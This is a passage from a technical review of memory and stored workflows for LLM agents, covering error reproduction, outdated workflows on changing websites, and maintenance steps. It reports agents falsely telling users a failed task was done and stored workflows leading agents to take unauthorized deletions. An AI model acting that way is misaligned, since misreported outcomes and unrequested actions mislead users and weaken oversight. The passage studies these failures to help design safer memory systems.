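If q were 0.5, α 0.4 and η 0.5, the formula would give 10%. A developer can stop the process by excluding affected trajectories, which makes q zero, or by rejecting every harmful rule, which makes η zero. The formula doesn't imply that errors accumulate, because rules written from unaffected trajectories might be harmful just as often.

### Ten rounds of learning

To see how different memories develop, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou ran agents through ten rounds on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a third text-based benchmark of simple science experiments. In each round, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory while the agent attempted a separate set of test tasks.

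They compared a memory of trajectories, a memory of rules and summaries written from them, and a joint memory with both. Their own design, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and task outcomes but no written guidance. For each new task, it does the following:

1. It looks up the results of up to ten similar past tasks to decide how to use its experience.
2. It retrieves up to five relevant trajectories. Depending on the first step, it gives them to the agent as they are, or has a language model write action patterns, a strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid.
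3. The agent attempts the task with this material.
4. The system stores the new trajectory and its outcome, and discards the guidance.

These are the success rates after the tenth round, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Benchmark | No memory | Trajectories | Written guidance | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
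| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
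| Gemma-4-31B | WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

Anti-Persistence did better than trajectories alone in all nine settings, averaging 59.9% compared with 53.5%. The joint memory did better than Anti-Persistence on ScienceWorld with Gemma, where Anti-Persistence's results also varied considerably between runs. Reflexion, an earlier method in which the agent writes reflections on its attempts, scored 98.0% on ALFWorld with Gemma, compared with 97.3% for Anti-Persistence.

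The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* overstates these results. Written guidance beat no memory in all nine settings, and the joint memory did so in eight. However, adding stored guidance to trajectories lowered success in seven settings.

The worst case is Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, where the agent did worse with the joint memory than with no memory. Its success rate declined in the later rounds, and by the end it made only about 1.2 model calls per task, compared with 5.3 when it had trajectories alone. It was stopping when it had hardly begun the experiment, so the decline may not be due to errors building up. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou say the results fit premature stopping but don't establish its cause.

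They also looked for error reproduction directly. They labelled a stored rule harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on those where it didn't. They then compared later rules built from the trajectories of agents that had read a harmful rule with later rules built from other trajectories. In most of the six settings, the first group contained a larger share of harmful rules. The biggest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

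This is weak evidence. A rule needs only three retrievals to receive a label. If the agent solves 43% of other tasks, a rule that it retrieved three times with one success would count as harmful. An old rule and its successor also tend to concern the same kind of task, so if that kind is difficult, both will look harmful even when neither contains a mistake. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, who call the audit descriptive, don't report the number of rules in each group and haven't checked the totals against the original logs.

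### Does discarding the guidance help?

A more direct test of Anti-Persistence keeps the system the same but stores its guidance instead of discarding it:

| Model | Benchmark | Discarded | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

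Storing the guidance clearly hurt performance in these tests, but that doesn't show that earlier mistakes were causing new ones. The system writes each piece of guidance for one task, so even accurate guidance can mislead an agent working on a different task.

A further test on WebShop supports this. When GPT-5.5 checked each new skill before it entered a memory of written guidance, success rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when Wang, Panaganti and Zhou added these checked skills to Anti-Persistence, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The skills stayed fixed, so they could not have reproduced any errors during the test. Either the checks missed many errors, or permanent advice hurts performance even when it is sound.

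Anti-Persistence's advantage also depends on its settings. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on WebShop, it scored 54.0% with the default values, compared with 50.7% for trajectories alone. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou report eight alternative values for how quickly old results lose weight and how many records the system retrieves. With each of these, Anti-Persistence scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below trajectories alone. Since these scores come from the same test tasks, part of the advantage may come from a favourable choice of settings.

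Anti-Persistence also saves few model calls. It made the fewest on average, at 9.3 per task, compared with 9.5 for trajectories alone and 9.5 for the joint memory. A call that includes five whole trajectories can also use many tokens, which matters more on the web than in a text game because web pages are long.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou acknowledge that discarding guidance doesn't remove errors from the trajectories. AgentDriver's memory contained no written rules, yet its mistakes still spread from one task to the next. Anti-Persistence limits this risk by writing action patterns and strategies only from successful attempts. A web agent would need a judge to identify those attempts, so the errors that contaminate AWM's workflows could also contaminate these patterns and strategies.

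Pruning is the obvious alternative. AutoRefine removes the lowest-scoring fifth of its eligible skills every two rounds, but it beat the unpruned guidance in only two of the nine settings, tied in one and lost in six. AutoRefine also finds and writes skills differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether pruning itself works.

### Unsafe habits from harmless tasks

Memory may also make an agent less safe even when none of it came from a failed attempt or a harmful request. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) cites a study by Zhao et al. (2026), separate from the work on Neural Procedural Memory, which found that agents behaved more unsafely when they reused experience from benign tasks.

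A stored workflow could lead a web agent to take actions that the user didn't authorize, because it preserves the actions but not the permission for them. Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to delete a spam review, and the agent stores the steps for finding and deleting reviews. Another manager later asks it to "deal with" some angry reviews. The agent might use the stored steps to delete them, whereas without the workflow it might have replied to the customers or asked what the manager wanted.

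A judge that checks for success wouldn't catch this, because the first deletion was what the manager wanted. WebArena's ground-truth evaluator could also overlook a harmful extra action elsewhere on the site, so the harm might not show up in task success rates. Researchers could test for it by giving agents risky or ambiguous requests, with and without workflows from harmless tasks, and counting the harmful actions.

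### Was the memory really to blame?

Lee and colleagues tried to identify which failures memory had caused. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and did not browse the web. They worked in a simulated retail service desk, a set of apps controlled through code, and three kinds of text world. Each memory came from runs by an agent without memory and stayed fixed during testing, so stored errors could affect later tasks but could not add new errors to the memory.

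They collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a run without memory, found the point where the two diverged, and assigned a cause:

| Cause | All five memory systems | AWM |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong item | 70 | 2 |
| It applied a valid item outside its scope | 41 | 11 |
| It misused a valid item | 45 | 13 |
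| It followed one item and missed a better one | 28 | 6 |
| No link to the memory | 171 | 36 |
| Total | 355 | 68 |

The model attributed 52% of all failures to memory, and 32 of AWM's 68. Only two of those 32 involved a wrong workflow. Most of the others resemble the ceiling-light case, in which the agent applied a reasonable routine to the wrong task or used it badly. AWM had an advantage in avoiding wrong workflows because Lee and colleagues gave it the true outcome of each training run, and it learned only from successes. With a judge that accepts many failed attempts, wrong workflows would probably cause a larger share of the failures.

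These attributions are uncertain because an agent can follow a memory item and then fail for another reason, and some failures would have happened without any memory. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding three times in a row and a 10% chance of failing the next time. Among 1,000 such tasks, about 73 would show three successes followed by a failure, which would look like harm from memory even if memory had no effect.

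Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory to see how much its results varied on their own. It failed in 9.7% of its attempts at tasks that it usually solved. Failure rates with AWM, ReasoningBank and ExpeL (an earlier method that keeps a list of rules) were about the same or higher. Part of the apparent damage from memory is therefore ordinary variation.

Better memories can reduce such failures. When Lee and colleagues gave the agent short lessons, each drawn from a single past run, the rate was 6.5%. Their full system, WikiTrace, also links every lesson to its original trajectory. The agent can open the trajectory when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed attempt. This lowered the rate to 4.5% and cut the number of failures that the model attributed to wrong or out-of-scope items from 26 to 13.

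One ALFWorld case shows why it helps to link a rule to the run it came from. ExpeL's memory contained a rule that a task was complete once an object lay beside a lit lamp. The agent followed this rule and failed a task that it could solve unaided. The run that produced the rule contradicted it.

WikiTrace averaged 90.2, compared with 87.0 for the lessons alone, 81.6 for AWM and 79.5 without memory. The gain from the lessons alone is evidence against discarding all written guidance. But these lessons came only from runs without memory, so the results don't show what would happen if the system kept writing new lessons from runs that used memory.

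Agents can also do almost as well with wrong skills as with none. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou had GPT-5.5 write useful and deliberately wrong versions of the same skills for 30 tasks in AppWorld, the same collection of simulated apps. Success was 23% without skills, 40% with the useful ones and 20% with the wrong ones. Compared with having no skills, that is about five more tasks completed with the useful ones and one fewer with the wrong ones.

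The evidence from web agents is similar. On WebArena's shopping site, about half of the times AWM built workflows with Gemini 3 Flash, it built them from failed attempts. Yet with the same step limit, AWM completed only about nine fewer of the 187 tasks than the plain agent. Many of those workflows must have contained sound steps, gone unused or done too little harm to change the outcome.

To show that a particular workflow caused a particular failure, a researcher would have to change that workflow and keep everything else the same. For the ceiling light, the test could run as follows:

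1. Reset the shop and run the agent about 20 times with its full memory.
2. Repeat this without the "Buy the highest-rated product" workflow, using the same step limit and page format.
3. Replace the workflow with an unrelated one of the same length, to check whether the extra text alone causes failures.
4. Restore the original workflow with steps for checking the price and comparing tied products.

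If the agent failed often in the first and third conditions but rarely in the second, prompt length would be the more likely cause. If it failed often only in the first, the missing checks would be the cause.

Testing whether the error reproduces would take one more stage. The researcher would have one group of agents attempt new tasks with the faulty workflow and another group attempt the same tasks without it. The researcher would then delete the workflow, induce new workflows from each group's trajectories, and count how many ignore the price. A higher count in the first group would show that the error had carried over into new workflows even after the original was deleted.

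## Keeping workflows correct as websites change

A workflow from a successful attempt can be wrong a month later because the website has changed. A better judge would not prevent this, since the original attempt did succeed. Someone has to notice the change, then correct or remove the workflows that depended on the old version.

### How a correct workflow becomes wrong

| Change | Stored step | After the change |
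|---|---|---|
| Moved button | Open a project's commit history through the "48 Commits" link | The site has a separate "History" button |
| Renamed field | Put the participants in "attendees" | The field's name is "guests" |
| Changed meaning | Choose priority 1 for the most urgent task | Priority 4 is the highest |

An agent will probably notice if a button has moved, because it won't find the button where it expects it. A change in meaning is much harder to spot. For example, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experience Rot* that priority 1 is the highest in some programming interfaces for the to-do list app Todoist, while priority 4 is the highest in others. If a website switched from one numbering to the other, the page might look the same, and an agent following an old workflow would choose priority 1, save the task and see no error.

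The best way to do a task can also change while the page's controls stay the same. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) gives the example of a workflow that finds the cheapest almonds and the cheapest rice crackers and adds up the two prices. This workflow can give the wrong answer if the shop introduces a discount on certain pairs. In one test, the two cheapest items cost $8 together, while a more expensive pair cost $7 after the discount.

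The agent in that test chose the $7 pair even with the outdated workflow in its prompt. Cao tried four kinds of mismatch in 32 combinations of task and memory, and the agent never made the mistakes that the outdated workflows were expected to cause. An outdated workflow may therefore do no harm if the agent has all the current facts. But Cao used one small model and ran each combination once. Cao also put the products, prices and discounts directly into the prompt, whereas a browsing agent might never open the page that mentions the discount.

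### What happened when GitLab changed

In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) tested outdated memories on real versions of GitLab, a site for managing software projects. They took 180 tasks from WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, and upgraded GitLab from version 15.7 to 16.11 and then 18.9. The tasks and project data stayed the same, but the layout and some page sequences changed.

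On each new version, every method ran once with an empty memory, which it filled as it worked, and once with the memory it had built on 15.7. In the second case, the researchers restored the old memory before each task, so the agent could not learn from the new version:

| Method | 16.11, starting empty | 16.11, old memory | 18.9, starting empty | 18.9, old memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 48.3% | 33.9% | 48.9% | 34.4% |
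| ReasoningBank | 51.7% | 41.1% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.7% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 61.7% |

With its old memory, AWM did 14.4 points worse on each version, or 26 out of 180 tasks. ReasoningBank did 10.6 points worse on one version and 11.1 on the other. Xu and colleagues cite these losses as 11 to 14 points.

Outdated workflows probably caused only part of the loss, because the agents that started with empty memories could also learn from one task to the next. But the agents with old memories had one advantage, since their memories came from the same 180 tasks. El Hattami and colleagues don't report how an agent with no memory did on the new versions, so it's unclear whether AWM's old workflows were worse than having none.

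Their logs suggest that the old memories often contained click identifiers and procedures that depended on the page's layout. AWM stores element numbers, which may explain some of its loss. A text memory that identified elements by role and label might have done better.

### Falling back from code to text

SKILL.nb, the system that El Hattami and colleagues propose, stores each workflow as a notebook that mixes text with runnable code. Each step has a goal, a written procedure, sometimes code, and two checks called gates. A step runs as follows:

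1. The first gate checks that the page is ready, for example that the agent has logged in.
2. If the step has code, the system runs it.
3. The second gate checks the result. For a step that opens a merge request, it looks for the right web address and for fields labelled "Source branch" and "Target branch".
4. If the code fails, the agent follows the written procedure. If that also fails, it works from the goal alone.
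5. If nothing passes the gates within the allowed number of attempts, the run ends and its record goes to maintenance.

In the commit-history example, code that clicks the old link would fail, but the agent could still read "open the project's commit history" and find the new button.

A step gets code only after enough runs support it, and it goes back to text if it needs repeated repairs. Maintenance agents, which are also language models, test proposed changes against earlier runs before releasing a new version.

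On GitLab 18.9, SKILL.nb completed 111 tasks with its old memory and 110 when it started with an empty memory, so the old workflows neither measurably helped nor hurt.

El Hattami and colleagues tested the gates' contribution separately by removing them on 258 difficult tasks. Success fell from 38.4% to 32.6%, and the share of previously passing tasks that failed after an update rose from 3.3% to 18.6%. They didn't repeat the GitLab upgrade without gates, so the fallback plausibly explains that result but remains unproven as the cause. A gate that checks web addresses and labels would also miss a change in meaning if both stayed the same.

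### Failures that look like successes

*Experience Rot* covers these less visible changes, though Xu and colleagues tested calls to software tools, not browsing. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed by one silent change. For example, if an agent used an old field name, the service accepted the call and ignored the field.

Six models each completed an earlier task and then a similar final one. In one set of tests, a number kept its range but changed its meaning, and the documentation gave only the range. Agents succeeded in 100% of the final tasks with valid experience, 63% with no experience, and 23% with outdated experience. Those without experience relied on their own assumptions, so they always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. In 92% of the failures with outdated experience, the agent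 told the user that the task was done.

Complete documentation didn't solve the problem, because experienced agents rarely looked at it. Even when the tool's definition listed the new field, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time. One model detected that a field was no longer in the definition but still used it because it had worked before.

These agents had the earlier task in their conversation. Xu and colleagues also tested written notes and reusable scripts, which are closer to workflow memory. Outdated experience lowered success by 20 to 30 points compared with valid experience in those tests, and by 53 points when the earlier task was in the conversation.

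They then tried several remedies for outdated experience in the conversation:

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| A notice that the service has changed | 50% | – |
| An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | – |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| An instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

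Reading back the result was the only remedy that worked well whether or not the documentation was complete. It took 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 without it, compared with about three for an agent with valid experience. Having the service return the stored record after every change took fewer calls, 4.6, and raised success from 45% to 79% in a separate test with complete documentation.

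A web agent is less likely to miss a renamed field, because it reads the current form before filling it in. It can also check its work afterward by reopening the saved record. In a case from Wang, Wu and colleagues, an agent followed a stored routine for changing a delivery address, then discovered that the routine had left the old state in the address. It reopened the form and selected the right state. Checking afterward can't undo an email or a payment, so the agent has to check those before it acts.

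### Step 1: Record where each workflow came from

For each workflow, the system should record the source trajectories, the date and the version of the site. Many websites don't publish a version number, so the system can instead save the labels of the buttons and fields that the workflow uses. It should also record which other workflows were in the agent's prompt when it produced the source trajectories, because a later decision to remove a workflow may depend on this.

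This record is mainly for the maintenance program, since the agent may ignore it. When Xu and colleagues added the service's version to a memory file, the loss from outdated experience fell only from 27 points to 20. A program could use the record more reliably. It could compare the saved labels with the current page and suspend any workflow whose labels have disappeared. This would catch a control that has been moved or renamed, but not one whose meaning has changed.

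### Step 2: Test it before admission

A new workflow should enter the memory only after it has helped on tasks that weren't used to create it. Lee and colleagues cite SkillOpt, a system that accepts changes to skills only after such a test. For web agents, the clearest evidence for this kind of testing comes from WebXSkill, whose routines did more harm than good when they were added without being checked.

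A few tests can miss a serious fault. If a workflow causes a failure in 10% of the tasks that use it, the chance that ten test tasks all miss the fault is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. It takes 29 tasks to bring that chance below 5%. Few sites will have that many suitable tasks for every workflow, so a developer might reserve the largest test sets for workflows that place orders or delete things.

The tests should also vary the task's wording and starting page, because a workflow that passes once may still fail fairly often. El Hattami and colleagues changed both when they reran tasks that each method had already solved, keeping the memory fixed. AWM succeeded in all three reruns on 71.6% of these tasks, compared with 91.7% for SKILL.nb. If the reruns were independent and the tasks equally hard, the success rates per run would be about 89% and 97%.

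### Step 3: Count gained and lost tasks separately

An overall success rate can hide damage. Suppose that a developer runs 50 shopping tasks with and without a new workflow called "Buy the highest-rated product":

| | Solved with the workflow | Failed with the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without it | 24 | 6 |
| Failed without it | 10 | 10 |

The agent completes 34 of 50 tasks, up from 30, which raises its success rate from 60% to 68%. It newly completes ten tasks but fails six that it completed before. If all six had a price limit, the developer could add a price check and keep the gains.

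Lee and colleagues count gains and losses this way for their own evidence-linked memory, WikiTrace, and for other systems. Across their five benchmarks, none of which involves web browsing, AWM gained about 61 tasks out of 821 and lost about 53, while WikiTrace gained about 113 and lost 26.

Some losses happen by chance, as Lee and colleagues showed by rerunning an agent without memory. A developer should therefore also run the agent without memory more than once, and look for losses beyond the variation between those runs. Losses concentrated in one kind of task are more suspicious than the same number scattered at random.

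### Step 4: Log each use, then revise or remove

Once a workflow is in use, the system should record every retrieval and its outcome. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, use such a log in a memory system called ReMe. For each entry, it counts the retrievals f and the number of times u that the entry contributed to a success. It removes the entry when:

f ≥ α and u / f ≤ β

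A new entry stays in memory for at least α uses. After that, it is removed if its success rate is at or below the threshold β.

ReMe did better with a memory that changed during use than with a fixed one. On AppWorld, the collection of simulated apps, the model Qwen3-32B succeeded on 42.0% of tasks with a changing memory and 31.5% with a fixed one. On BFCL-V3, another tool-use benchmark, the difference was only 0.1 points. The changing version also adds lessons from new successes, so these results don't show how much removing lessons contributed.

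A running average reacts slowly when a site changes. Suppose a workflow succeeded in 45 of its first 50 uses, then stopped working. With β at 0.5, the system would remove it only after 40 failures in a row, when u / f reached 45/90. If the system counted only the last ten uses, about five failures would be enough. The shorter count would also remove more good workflows by chance, so suspending and retesting a failing workflow would be better than deleting it immediately.

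The threshold should also depend on how hard the tasks are. If an agent completes 30% of a certain kind of task without a workflow and 45% with one, a threshold of 0.5 would remove a useful workflow.

Both numbers depend on correctly labeling each run as a success or failure, and ordinary use seldom provides reliable labels. If a judge accepts an agent's false report of success, an outdated workflow can keep an excellent record. When outcomes are misjudged, removal can also do harm, as it did in one of Xiong and colleagues' experiments, where a language model chose what to delete. Occasionally reading back the stored result would provide better evidence for the log.

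Some workflows need only a small correction. To decide when a workflow is no longer worth keeping, SKILL.nb uses the number of tokens that past repairs took. For each step, it divides the tokens used on repairs by the most tokens any single repair used in earlier logs, and caps the result at 1. The workflow's score is the average over its steps. A workflow with four steps valued at 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 scores 0.375. It would go to review for retirement at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.5, two of the values that El Hattami and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that this measure gives little weight to a critical repair that used few tokens.

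A workflow is easier to repair if its parts are separate. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) describes a design that separates the steps, the ways of finding page elements, and the rules for recovering from problems. If a button moves, the agent can update how to find it without rewriting the steps. Any edit can introduce a fault, so a revised workflow should go through the same tests as a new one. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), which traces the revision histories of 3,159 skills for coding agents, describes the effects of such edits on agents as understudied.

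### Step 5: Link each lesson to its evidence

Each lesson should keep a link to its source run, as in WikiTrace. In runs where agents followed these links, the evidence changed their plan 43% of the time. The links helped most when a blocked agent looked up a specific fact, with a 17.3-point advantage over the same lessons without links. Each task cost 1.17 times as much on average.

A link from a workflow to its source trajectory helps an agent find mistakes in how the lesson was drawn, but it may not reveal that the lesson is out of date. If a workflow recommends priority 1, its source trajectory will show that priority 1 worked at the time, which may even make the agent more confident in the outdated advice. The link therefore needs the date and site version from step 1, and the agent still has to check the current page.

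Lee and colleagues put all lessons in the prompt and don't revise or delete them. If the memory kept growing for months, the system would also need to delete some lessons or retrieve them selectively.

### Step 6: Roll back and check what came from it

A system should keep old versions of a workflow so that a developer can restore one after a bad edit. SKILL.nb keeps even retired workflows for this purpose. If the website itself has changed, restoring an older version may make matters worse, and suspending the workflow is safer.

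Removing a workflow can leave its mistake in other entries, through the error reproduction that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe. The records from step 1 make it possible to look for them:

1. Find the trajectories in which an agent had the removed workflow in its prompt.
2. Find the workflows that came from those trajectories.
3. Suspend any that contain the same mistake, and retest the others.
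4. Repeat the search for each workflow that fails.

When the whole memory goes into every prompt, as in AWM, a faulty workflow may have influenced nearly every later trajectory on a busy site. After removing it, a developer could look for inherited errors by first checking workflows that share steps with it. *SkillWiki* (2026) has a graph of sources, dependencies and earlier versions that would support this search. No experiments have yet shown how many inherited errors such a search would find.

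### What human reviewers can catch

People can read a workflow before an agent uses it, but a change to a model's weights is much harder to read. Han and colleagues rate memory stored outside the model as the best supported for tracing sources, controlling permissions and recording deletions. A reviewer who knows the shop could see that "Buy the highest-rated product" has no price check, or that a refund function always enters the same complaint. But the reviewer would have to open the site and try the workflow to find a renamed field or a changed priority scale.

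People who check workflows also have a lot to read, since a single run of AWM on a shopping site can produce dozens of them. In *SkillWiki*'s design, software agents propose and review most changes, but users can overrule them at any point. *ReUseIt* (2025) is designed to show users where and why a web agent failed, so they can correct it without replaying every action. It then adds their feedback to the workflow.

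These designs make review easier, but there is little direct evidence on how many faults reviewers catch. Cao and colleagues, who built ReMe, cite Xiong and colleagues when they write that harmful entries remain even after human validation, but Xiong and colleagues used known answers in place of human reviewers. Researchers could test this directly by inserting known faults into some workflows, mixing them with sound ones, and asking reviewers which to admit. They should count the faults reviewers miss and the sound workflows reviewers reject, and give some reviewers access to the live site.

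Review before deployment is also limited because an agent that keeps adding workflows changes after the company has tested it. El Hattami and colleagues ran AWM through the same 812 tasks five times, keeping its memory from one round to the next. Its success rate fell from 46.4% in the first round to 39.4% in the fifth. The later rounds used different wording and starting pages, which may explain part of the fall, but a company that approved the agent based on the first round would still have overestimated its later performance.

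A company can avoid this by freezing the memory that it tested. The agent can still propose workflows, but they stay out of its prompt until the next tested release. That delays useful additions, so the company might release search routines every week but hold back for closer review any workflow that spends money or deletes records. It should also be able to suspend a workflow immediately when the site changes, then test the remaining memory, because removing a workflow can affect other tasks.
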